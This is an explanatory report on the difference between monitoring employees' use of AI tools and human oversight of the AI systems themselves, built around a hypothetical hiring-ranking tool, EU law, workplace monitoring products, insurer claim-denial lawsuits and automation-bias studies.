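# Monitoring the People Who Use AI Versus Overseeing the AI Itself

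## Users, reviewers and AI systems: who or what is being watched

Organisations control their use of artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. User monitoring covers what people do with AI, including which tools they open, what they type, what data they share and whether they follow company policy. Human oversight covers what the AI system itself decides or does, and includes the power to correct or stop it. Both involve logs, dashboards and someone whose job title suggests responsibility, so an organisation can easily have a lot of user monitoring and no oversight. An organisation that uses an AI system is usually called the deployer, and the company that develops and supplies the system is the provider. A user is a person who works with the system, and an overseer is a person assigned to watch it and step in when it goes wrong.

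A hypothetical employer uses an AI tool to rank 10,000 job applications a month. Each month, the tool gets 200 rankings wrong, placing good candidates near the bottom or weak ones near the top. The employer logs the prompts its staff type into AI tools, blocks unapproved tools, and trains its recruiters, but nobody checks the rankings. All three controls can work as intended, with no leaked data or unapproved apps, and still not catch any of the 200 errors.

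Ranking tools of this sort are on the market. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance describes one that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores or a list such as a "top 5", which recruiters can override. The campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation, and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so at least one of the scores was wrong. Generic CVs written by AI also outscored human-written ones, although they left out obvious information. Two platforms are too few to establish an industry-wide error rate, and the 2% in the example is an assumption.

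The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission counts tools that rank job candidates as high-risk even where recruiters can override them. The Commission's *Article 14* text requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, this duty applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. An employer that mistakes user monitoring for oversight may therefore lack the control that the law requires.

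### The task and the people who oversee it

Separating the work from its supervision helps show what the invented employer lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) does this with two layers. The task layer contains everything involved in doing the job: the task, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the organisation's rules and procedures. For the employer, these are the sorting of applications, the ranking tool, the recruiters and any hiring rules set by the personnel department.

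The oversight layer also has people, and often its own software and organisation, but it exists to reduce the risks that arise in the task layer. Its people monitor what happens there, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene if necessary. They then check the effect of the intervention and repeat the process. Gaube and colleagues count this as oversight only where an organisation has assigned people to it and trained them, so a recruiter who happens to notice a strange ranking does not qualify.

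Under this scheme, recruiters and the AI tool both belong to the task layer, so an overseer has to watch both. An employer that watches only its recruiters misses the tool, which produces the rankings.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. In real-time oversight, the overseer can stop or change a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight tracks the system's behaviour across many cases and can lead to retraining the system or redesigning the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

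They apply this to a hiring tool similar to the one in the example. Applicants film themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and a second, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, turns them into a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. The tool's known weakness is that poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager oversees the tool in real time, using a warning display that shows audio quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician monitors whether scores shift for particular groups of applicants and can stop the scoring module. A compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness and can also stop the module.

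The running example shows why so many people are involved. Suppose twenty recruiters share the 10,000 applications equally. Each handles 500 and meets about ten of the 200 wrong rankings. If most of those 200 concern applicants with foreign degrees, each recruiter sees only a handful of odd cases over a month, which gives them little reason to suspect a pattern. Someone who has all 10,000 results in one table is much more likely to see it, but may do so too late for an applicant who has already been rejected.

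Writers on oversight disagree about how much of this counts as oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) concentrates on real-time oversight, because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, include reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's parameters, but treat monitoring system performance as a separate duty that may fall to the same person. Gaube and colleagues' wide definition is more useful for the employer, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for catching errors that only show up across many cases.

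The three agree on the core point that a person supervises the system and can affect what it does. But their agreement is less independent than it looks, because the EDPS takes its definition from Sterz and colleagues, and two of that paper's authors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked on *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

### In the loop and on the loop

People who want to reassure others about an AI system often say that there is a "human in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) object that the phrase covers jobs with little in common, from the person who labels training examples for a learning system to the manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They distinguish these roles by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is *in* the loop, which Baum and Laux call a gate. If it would, but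 the person could have prevented or changed the decision, the person is *on* the loop, which they call a switch.

Two versions of the employer's software show the difference. In one, a ranking takes effect only after a recruiter clicks "approve". The other sends rejections at midnight to everyone in the bottom half of the list unless a recruiter steps in first. The screens could look almost the same, but if the recruiter falls ill, the first version stops and the second keeps sending rejections. A well-known scale of automation levels from 2000 places the two versions one step apart, at levels 5 and 6. Baum and Laux object that this step hides a change in the kind of role the human has.

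A person on the loop can also act at different times. A recruiter who checks the list before midnight can still save an individual applicant from rejection. An auditor who reads last week's rankings can only improve future rankings, unless the employer holds back the rejections until the audit is over. A manager can set limits in advance, for instance by forbidding the tool to reject anyone for certain posts, and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux count all three as on-the-loop control and call them synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory, respectively.

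Baum and Laux think a click of approval proves very little about oversight, even though a gate seems like the stronger safeguard because nothing passes it without a human. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared for the role who is in a position to consciously monitor the system, and to intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. A recruiter who must click "approve" 500 times a month, and does, is a working part of the process, much like the ranking tool. The recruiter is fully a human in the loop but may meet none of the criteria for an overseer.

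One can object that a required approval includes the power to refuse. A recruiter who reads each application and rejects the bad rankings protects applicants as well as any outsider could. In Baum and Laux's terms, this recruiter fills two roles at once, so their claim that an overseer, as overseer, always stands outside the decision process is partly a choice about words. The claim is useful in practice because it changes what counts as evidence of oversight. A record of 10,000 approvals shows only that someone clicked 10,000 times, so an employer that wants to show oversight needs other evidence. The lack of a record can also mislead, because an overseer on the loop may watch closely all month, find nothing to correct and leave no trace. Baum and Laux regard this watchful inaction as a large part of good oversight.

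An intervention can also target something other than the AI. Baum and Laux allow five targets: the AI system, the tools of the person inside the process, that person, the surrounding organisation, and the output before it takes effect. The employer could suspend the ranking tool for jobs it handles badly, redesign the recruiters' screen so that the ranking appears only after they have read the application, retrain a recruiter who approves everything, or halve the number of applications each recruiter must clear in a day. Someone could also move a misplaced applicant up the list.

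If an overseer may act on the recruiters, then watching recruiters can be part of overseeing the AI, depending on what the employer watches them for. For example, a log showing that one recruiter approved 500 rankings in an afternoon is evidence about whether wrong rankings reach applicants, and retraining that recruiter would be an intervention in the hiring process. It may also be sensible for the security team to search the prompt log for pasted salary data, but that addresses a different risk and does not change the rankings.

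### What a control observes and what it can change

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they list four things an effective overseer needs. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which remedies exist and what they would do. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Self-control* is the ability to keep one's attention on the job, and having *fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk.

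Gaube and colleagues tie epistemic access to monitoring and causal power to intervention. These two conditions apply to any control, whether a person or software carries it out, if we ask what the control observes and what it can change.

Recording an AI system's outputs is not enough to observe its errors. Microsoft documents a product called Data Security Posture Management, whose activity log includes users' prompts and the AI's responses, though only the prompts for unmanaged AI apps in the Edge browser. If such a log covered the employer's ranking tool, it might contain all 200 wrong rankings, but nobody would have observed an error until somebody compared the rankings with the applications. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point when they divide monitoring into three requirements: the overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it, and interpret them correctly.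 A full log meets only the first, and only if it includes the application as well as the ranking.

Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer must be able to change things, and that a "mere observer" is not enough. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. They are fairly flexible about the form this power takes. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

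The EDPS describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise school grades in place of teachers' predictions. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Applied to six controls that the invented employer has or could add, the two questions give these answers:

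| Control | What does it observe? | What can it change? | Effect on the 200 wrong rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt logging | What staff type into AI tools, and in some products the responses | A user's access or conduct | None; at best the log contains them |
| Blocking unapproved tools | Which tools staff try to open | Whether a tool opens | None, because the ranking tool has approval |
| Training recruiters | Nothing while the tool runs | How recruiters read and question a ranking | None until recruiters also have to check rankings |
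| Decision review | One ranking and the application behind it | That ranking, before it takes effect | Corrects those that the reviewer recognises |
| System-level monitoring | Results across many applications | The tool's settings, or whether it stays in use | Can expose a pattern; helps past applicants only if someone reopens their cases |
| Stop button | Nothing | Whether the tool runs | None until someone finds a reason to press it |

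Training is the awkward case among the employer's existing controls. A recruiter who has learned where the tool goes wrong could catch errors, but only if the job includes looking at the application behind the ranking, and here it does not. Blocking would also be a different kind of control if it targeted the tool rather than its users, though the same software might enforce both. If the employer found that the tool ranked apprentices badly and barred it from apprenticeships, it would be setting limits on the AI in advance. This is Baum and Laux's anticipatory control, provided that someone keeps checking the results and adjusting the limits.

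Good answers to both questions are necessary but not enough. A reviewer with access to every file and full authority to override may still be bored or indifferent, so the conditions about the person also matter. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

### When the user is also the overseer

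In many offices, the only person who could plausibly catch a wrong output is the person using the tool. Gaube and colleagues' scheme allows for this because its boxes stand for roles, and one person can fill several. In their example, a radiologist uses an AI system to read scans, overrides it when it is wrong and reports the pattern of errors to others. The radiologist is both a user in the task layer and a real-time overseer in the oversight layer. The hiring manager they describe also has both roles.

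The hiring manager in that example answers to a group leader for finishing the task successfully and quickly, and time-to-hire is one measure of success. Stopping to question a ranking takes time. Baum and Laux identify this conflict of interest, along with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They grant that using a system gives a person familiarity and engagement that an outside observer often lacks, but the user may lose the observer's distance.

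They also describe a slower way to lose it. A clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to see danger as the system's models represent it, even when overriding an alert. Similarly, after a year with the ranking tool, a recruiter could come to think of a good application as one that resembles those the tool ranks highest. The recruiter's second opinion would then partly repeat the tool's. No log of prompts would reveal this, and the recruiter might not notice it either.

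Baum and Laux offer two remedies. The first is architectural and leaves the user in the double role, but puts someone independent at the systemic or compliance level. In the invented company, the recruiters would keep using the rankings, and a person outside the recruitment team would check a sample every month, with the authority to suspend the tool. The second remedy is epistemic. The system should show users where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. For some applications, a second recruiter could assess the candidate without seeing the ranking, and the software could then show the first recruiter where the two assessments differ.

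Baum and Laux present these remedies as ways to reduce the tension, and say that neither removes it. Their paper is conceptual and tests neither remedy. The independent check looks more reliable for the employer because it does not depend on the recruiters' alertness, and only it would reveal a mistake that all the recruiters had learned to make. The second remedy, however, reaches an applicant before the decision takes effect.

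Adding overseers can also dilute responsibility. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they documented the roles in their hiring case, which had two formally designated overseers. A recruiter might let a doubtful ranking pass, expecting the auditor to catch it at the end of the month, while the auditor, who sees only a sample, assumes that the recruiter has read the application.

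## Controls that watch the people who use AI

Companies watched for leaked files and forbidden software long before their staff had chatbots, and many of the controls they now apply to AI are extensions of those older ones. Microsoft, for example, builds its AI controls from its existing Purview data-security products. Microsoft's documentation is detailed enough to trace each control from the data that goes in to the person who acts on the result. But it is a vendor's manual, so it describes how the controls should work and gives no figures on how many leaks they catch.

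### Finding the tools that nobody approved

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. To find them, Microsoft's software inspects the organisation's internet traffic for connections to known AI services, including chatbots and interfaces that let programs call a model directly. It looks up each service in a catalogue that scores its risk on security, compliance and legal factors. A dashboard shows which AI services are in use, who uses them, how often, and how much data those users send and receive. An administrator then decides whether to talk to the users, watch the service or block it. Microsoft advises companies to discover and monitor services before blocking any.

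The catalogue lists over 31,000 cloud apps by Microsoft's count, but by default the software cannot discover an app that is missing from it. A CV-screening app from a small start-up with forty customers might well be missing. The byte counts also don't show what was uploaded. A recruiter who sends 20 megabytes to a chatbot may have uploaded a folder of applications or a few holiday photos, so the administrator can use the figure for little more than deciding where to look.

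In the running example, the ranking tool could get 200 rankings wrong in a month and still have an excellent risk score, because the score rates the tool's security and legal standing, not its accuracy.

### What a user may open and what the AI may read

Access rights determine who can use an AI tool. If the tool searches company files, they also determine what it can retrieve for each user. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs, runs each prompt with the access rights of the person who typed it. For example, a recruiter who cannot open the payroll folder cannot use Copilot to summarise it.

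This control works only as well as the access rights it relies on. If a personnel manager once shared a salary list with the whole company by mistake, it might have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look, but an assistant that searches everything can include it in an answer. Microsoft acknowledges that generative AI makes this kind of oversharing worse.

Sensitivity labels are a second barrier. An organisation can mark a file "Highly Confidential" and set a rule that keeps its content out of Copilot's answers, although the file may still appear in the citations. Microsoft says the rule does not cover calendar invites, emails sent before 2025, or files stored outside two of its own services.

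Labels come closer to controlling the AI than the other controls in this group, because they change what the system reads. But their purpose is to protect confidential information, and they can make an answer worse if they block a file the system needed.

### Inspecting the prompt

When a user submits a prompt to Copilot, prompt inspection compares the text with a list of what Microsoft calls sensitive information types. These are patterns such as credit card and passport numbers, and an organisation can add its own, like the names of secret projects. If the text matches, Copilot does not answer, and the user sees a message that the request cannot go through. In a milder setting, Copilot still answers from the company's own files but does not pass the prompt to a web search. On Windows computers, a related control can stop an employee from pasting credit card numbers into outside services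 such as ChatGPT, or show a warning that the employee can override.

The trade publication cloudmagazin (2026) reported in May that this kind of protection for Copilot had been generally available since the end of April, although Microsoft's own page still describes prompt blocking as a preview. The starting settings matter more than this label, because Microsoft's default policy begins in simulation mode, which logs a match but lets the prompt through. An employer could therefore truthfully report that it has prompt inspection in place even if it isn't stopping any leaks.

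Microsoft also says that the check covers only the text of the prompt and cannot scan files uploaded with it, a limit that a hiring department would soon run into. Copilot refuses to answer if a recruiter types an applicant's passport number into the prompt, but the check misses the same number in an attached application.

### Logs with and without the output

"We log all AI use" can describe records with very different levels of detail. The least detailed hold only metadata. A standard Microsoft audit record gives the user, the time, the program and the files that Copilot opened to produce its answer. It can also flag a suspected jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions. The prompt and the response appear only as ID numbers. In a guide for security analysts, Microsoft lists this as a known gap and directs them to a separate tool to read the text. A reviewer with only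 the audit record therefore couldn't find an error in Copilot's answer, such as a wrong ranking.

Other logs record the prompt but not the answer, as Microsoft's do for unmanaged AI apps used in its Edge browser. If a recruiter pastes five CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best candidate, the log shows that someone used an unapproved tool for hiring, which the employer may forbid, but not which candidate the chatbot picked.

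The most complete logs include both the user's prompts and the AI's responses. For supported apps, Microsoft stores both in the user's mailbox, where investigators can search them and export them for a court case. However, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom assistants, administrators can set retention policies so that neither is kept.

A company can store every AI output without checking any of them. Microsoft offers software that scans stored responses for sensitive data, harassment, threats and adult content. A response that reads "applicant 4,117: position 9,300" contains none of these, so the software would pass it, as designed, even if the position were wrong. Only someone who read the application could find that error.

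The people who run these controls may not have permission to read the prompts and responses. For example, one of the Microsoft roles that can write the rules for Copilot prompts doesn't include access to either. This is a sensible protection for employees' privacy, but it also means that a person can manage a company's AI data controls full time without ever seeing an output.

Keeping outputs is still worthwhile. An employer that discovers in March that its tool misread foreign degrees can go back to January's applicants only if it kept their rankings.

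### Policies and training records

The least technical controls are a written policy on AI use and a course about it. The data are signatures and course completions, the rule is a deadline, and the output is a list of people who missed it. A manager then follows up with them. Such lists are easy to produce and to show to an auditor, which may explain some of their appeal.

Microsoft sells software called Compliance Manager, with templates that help a company assess itself against AI regulations. Microsoft's two examples of what the templates cover are monitoring AI interactions and preventing data loss in AI applications. Both are user monitoring, so the employer could complete both without anyone reading a ranking.

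### Providers that watch their customers

AI companies also monitor users, and they can do so across all their customers. A provider can run classifiers on requests to its models to look for signs of fraud, malware or work on weapons. When a classifier flags an account, staff can read the conversations, warn the customer or suspend the account. The provider can also require proof of identity before it grants access to sensitive capabilities, such as finding security holes in software. Anthropic and OpenAI have banned accounts for misuse and published reports on some of the cases.

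Deployers cannot replace monitoring by the AI provider, because a criminal group using AI is its own deployer and will not install software to block its own prompts. A provider may also notice the same scam running through a dozen accounts that look unrelated to outsiders.

Provider screening does nothing about the 200 wrong rankings. An employer that ranks job applicants is an honest customer with a permitted purpose, so its account contains no misuse for a classifier to detect, however badly the tool ranks.

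### Fifty flagged prompts and 200 wrong rankings

Suppose the employer's prompt inspection flags 50 prompts in a month for containing applicants' personal data. The security team investigates and finds that all 50 breached policy. It stops the data from leaving, speaks to the recruiters concerned and closes the cases, which is an excellent result by the standards of data protection.

None of the 50 flagged prompts concerns a wrong ranking, so all 200 errors remain. A more sensitive filter would not remove them, even if it flagged 500 prompts. If the ranking tool reads applications as they arrive, no recruiter types a prompt for the filter to inspect.

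If the security team had instead picked 50 rankings at random and read the applications behind them, it could have expected to find one error, given the 2% error rate. It would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one, assuming it could recognise an error when it saw one. One error is little to find in a month of reading, but reading the 50 flagged prompts could not have revealed any.

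Checking an AI's outputs can miss harm caused by its users. A reviewer who checked all 10,000 rankings with perfect judgement would find none of the 50 leaks, because they happened in a different tool and didn't affect the rankings. Output checks can also miss a malicious customer, because a well-written phishing email is a good output by most measures of quality, and the harm lies in who asked for it and why. Organisations therefore have good reasons to watch users, and an employer that dropped prompt inspection to pay for ranking checks could find faulty rankings but would miss the leaks.

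### What monitoring costs the people it covers

A log of employees' prompts records what they did not know and sometimes what worried them. For example, an employee may ask a chatbot about a medical condition or how to answer a hostile manager. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to such a log if it identifies the employee. The employer needs a lawful ground for keeping the log and must tell staff about it. If the processing is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must also assess the impact beforehand.

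Microsoft replaces usernames with pseudonyms in two of its monitoring products and restricts who can see which data. These measures protect employees from curious colleagues on the security team. They offer less protection from the employer, who has to identify an employee to warn or dismiss them after an investigation.

A 2002 EU directive also requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult staff representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. A new prompt log may or may not count as such a change, and a company can avoid the question by describing the log as a security update.

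Employees can also evade these controls. A recruiter whose prompt Copilot refuses can photograph the application and ask a chatbot on a personal phone, using a mobile connection that the company's traffic inspection doesn't cover. If the number of flagged prompts falls from 50 to 20 the following month, the recruiters may have become more careful, or they may have switched to their phones. The dashboard looks the same in both cases, but in the second the employer is worse off than before because it can no longer see what data the recruiters share. An approved tool that does the job well is probably the best defence, although it gives the employer one more system to check.

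People also adapt to being measured in ways that can harm them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which ride-hailing drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Office workers rarely face such serious risks, but a recruiter who knows that software counts every override of the ranking tool has a reason to override it less often. If they do, the monitoring would weaken the one check that might catch a wrong ranking.

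### When the monitoring tool needs an overseer

Monitoring tools used to assess people can be wrong. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third of whom said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from one US state, so they don't establish a general error rate, but they make it hard to treat automated suspension as a neutral security measure.

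Errors can also occur when the data are accurate. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on the system that the delivery company Deliveroo used to give riders access to shifts. The system cut the access of riders who had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. It may have recorded every absence correctly, but the court found the penalty unlawful.

The AI Act covers some of these controls. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and its fourth point deals with employment. The Brussels think tank FEPS identifies two groups of systems under that point: those for recruiting and selecting people, and those for decisions about people already at work. The second group includes AI that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The strict duties for this group start on the same day as those for hiring tools, according to The Next Web's *EU employment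 law 2026 moved the burden of proof to you*.

Where the line falls depends on what the tool does. A filter that recognises credit card numbers only matches text against a pattern and does not evaluate anyone. A product that uses machine learning to identify employees who may be leaking data is closer to the line. Microsoft's Insider Risk Management works roughly this way and includes a template for risky AI use. Its stated purpose is security, so a lawyer could argue that it falls outside the category. That argument would be harder to make if managers used its results in appraisals.

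An employer that buys such a tool to show "human oversight" of its ranking system could therefore end up with two high-risk systems and no one overseeing either.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through a website or an app. Around 43 million people in the EU work this way. Article 10, titled "Human oversight of automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems", requires humans to oversee the monitoring as well as the decisions.

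The definition of an automated monitoring system covers any electronic system that a platform uses to monitor, supervise or evaluate work, or to support those tasks, which would include customer ratings and location tracking. A platform may not use these systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. It also may not try to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in collective action, or infer traits such as health, religion or migration status. These bans protect the self-employed as well as employees, and they apply from recruitment onward.

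The European Union requires platforms to be open about the monitoring that remains lawful. A platform must tell workers in plain language what it monitors, why and who receives the data, by their first working day and again before relevant changes. It must assess the impact on data protection, ask workers for their views and give the assessment to their representatives. The duty to consult representatives explicitly covers the introduction of monitoring systems. It is less clear whether an ordinary employer must consult them about a prompt log. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert to advise the representatives.

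The platform must also evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how individual decisions made or supported by its automated systems affect workers and their equal treatment. The people who carry out this oversight need competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for using that authority. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. Protection from dismissal matters because, even with good screens and good training, an overseer who keeps overruling a profitable system may otherwise soon lose the job.

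Two years is too long to wait for a courier who has just lost access to the app, so the directive also gives workers rights in individual cases. Only a human may suspend or terminate an account. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The human decision is still a weak point, because a clerk can confirm suspensions mechanically. The written reasons and the review make this harder to hide, since a clerk who hasn't examined the case will struggle to give a precise answer when a courier complains.

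*AI Auditing under Labour Law* contrasts the AI Act, which centres on assessing a system before use, with the directive, which centres on evaluating it afterwards and involves workers in the evaluation. The later evaluation seems more valuable for a monitoring tool, because habits like the drivers' unsafe rides appear only after people have worked under the system for a while.

The invented employer is not a platform, so the directive gives its recruiters none of these rights. For now, most platform workers do not have them in national law either. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), published the next day. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia,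 Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already meet parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three countries, not including Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's regional governments, called on the federal government to present a bill in time.

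Governments that miss the deadline risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice, which ordered Germany to pay €34 million in 2025 over a delayed law on whistle-blowers. In the meantime, workers have to rely on other laws, which are sometimes effective. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. The fine came more than three months before the deadline, which the Netherlands went on to miss.

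## Human review of individual decisions

Decision review, in which a person checks a single AI output before it takes effect, can correct the employer's 200 wrong rankings one at a time, whereas monitoring recruiters' prompts leaves them in place. How many rankings it corrects depends on the reviewer, and experiments on reviewers are fairly discouraging.

At the hypothetical employer, a review might start when the ranking tool places applicant 4,117 at position 9,300. The reviewer's screen shows the ranking, the application and perhaps the tool's reasons. The reviewer reads the application, forms a judgement and compares it with the ranking. They accept the ranking or override it by moving the applicant, and the resulting list determines who gets an interview.

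Human review of an AI's ranking of job applicants can fail at several points. The screen may show a score without the application behind it. The reviewer may see the low ranking first and read the application looking for reasons to agree. A reviewer who disagrees may still click "accept" if an override means filling in a long form. An override has no effect if the hiring manager is working from a copy of the original list.

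### What a reviewer needs

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, says a clinician needs knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge an AI system's output. A recruiter needs all five too. Knowledge, information and authority are close to the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of any overseer.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. At 10,000 applications a month and 20 working days, the employer receives 500 rankings a day. If two full-time reviewers split these evenly and each work seven and a half hours without breaks, they have 108 seconds for each ranking. If a proper reading takes five minutes, they can review 180 applications a day, and the employer would need six reviewers for all 500.

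In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were about screen design, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

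The employer could have its two reviewers check only borderline cases. If 100 of the day's 500 rankings fall near the cut-off for an interview, the reviewers could spend nine minutes on each. But nobody would read the application of a strong applicant whom the tool ranked 9,300th, far below the cut-off. The worst errors would therefore get the least attention, unless someone also checked a random sample of results.

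### Sign-off at American health insurers

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which policyholders allege that doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied payment for treatments after almost no review. The policyholders say that Cigna's PxDx system picked out treatments that did not match preset criteria, and that the doctors then denied payment in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. The doctors allegedly denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

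If the figures are right, 300,000 reviews took doctors 100 hours. At the 108 seconds per review that the employer's reviewers have, they would have taken 9,000 hours.

Cigna disputes the allegations. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the 1.2-second figure comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which cited corporate documents, and that Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx may well be simpler than a modern AI system, since comparing treatments with preset criteria requires no machine learning. But a doctor who does not open the file cannot spot a wrongful denial, however simple the software that proposed it.

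The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. In March 2025 it found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and narrowed the case. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The dispute is therefore partly about whether signing off on a batch counts as the review Cigna promised.

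By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed to finish arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Reviewers can also lack the authority to disagree. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary built to estimate how many days of care a patient should need. Internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so even staff who read every file carefully would have almost no room to act on what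 they found.

The lawsuit over nH Predict, filed in November 2023, has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. It alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The error rate among patients who didn't appeal could be much lower than the 90% people often quote for the tool, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is more troubling for anyone who hopes that appeals will make up for weak review.

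### Automation bias among clinicians

Even reviewers with enough time and authority can accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) connects this automation bias to the AI Act, which expects overseers to remain alert to it, and cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals. The clinicians checked the same 200 MRI scans for torn knee ligaments twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and its confidence level and once without, in random order. Beforehand, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's right and wrong answers and warned them not to rely on it completely.

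With the AI's help, the clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of them (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had answered correctly without it. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias.

The AI's advice still raised average accuracy overall, from 87.2% to 96.4%, and in 833 readings a clinician who had been wrong alone was right with the advice. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should care most about that gain. But whether the clinicians worked as a check on the tool depends on how they did in the readings where the AI was wrong.

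In the study's breakdown of results, the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings. Clinicians did worse on those scans when they saw the AI's answer. They were right about 67% of the time, compared with 77% when they worked alone, so they failed to correct about a third of the AI's errors. A few of their changes from a right answer to a wrong one may have been ordinary inconsistency, since they occasionally made such changes even when the AI was right.

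The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. An employer therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether they think independently.

The effect was much larger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

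If the employer's reviewers did as badly, those with little experience would catch about 40 of the 200 wrong rankings, and those with a lot would catch about 91. These figures are only illustrations, because rating a mammogram is a different task from reading a job application. Errors were also unusually common in the experiment, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. They were even more common in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), which used 20 brain scans, half of them with at least one false finding by the AI. Researchers need many errors to measure anything with so few readers. In ordinary work, where perhaps one ranking in 50 is wrong, a reviewer has more reason to trust the tool and may be easier to mislead.

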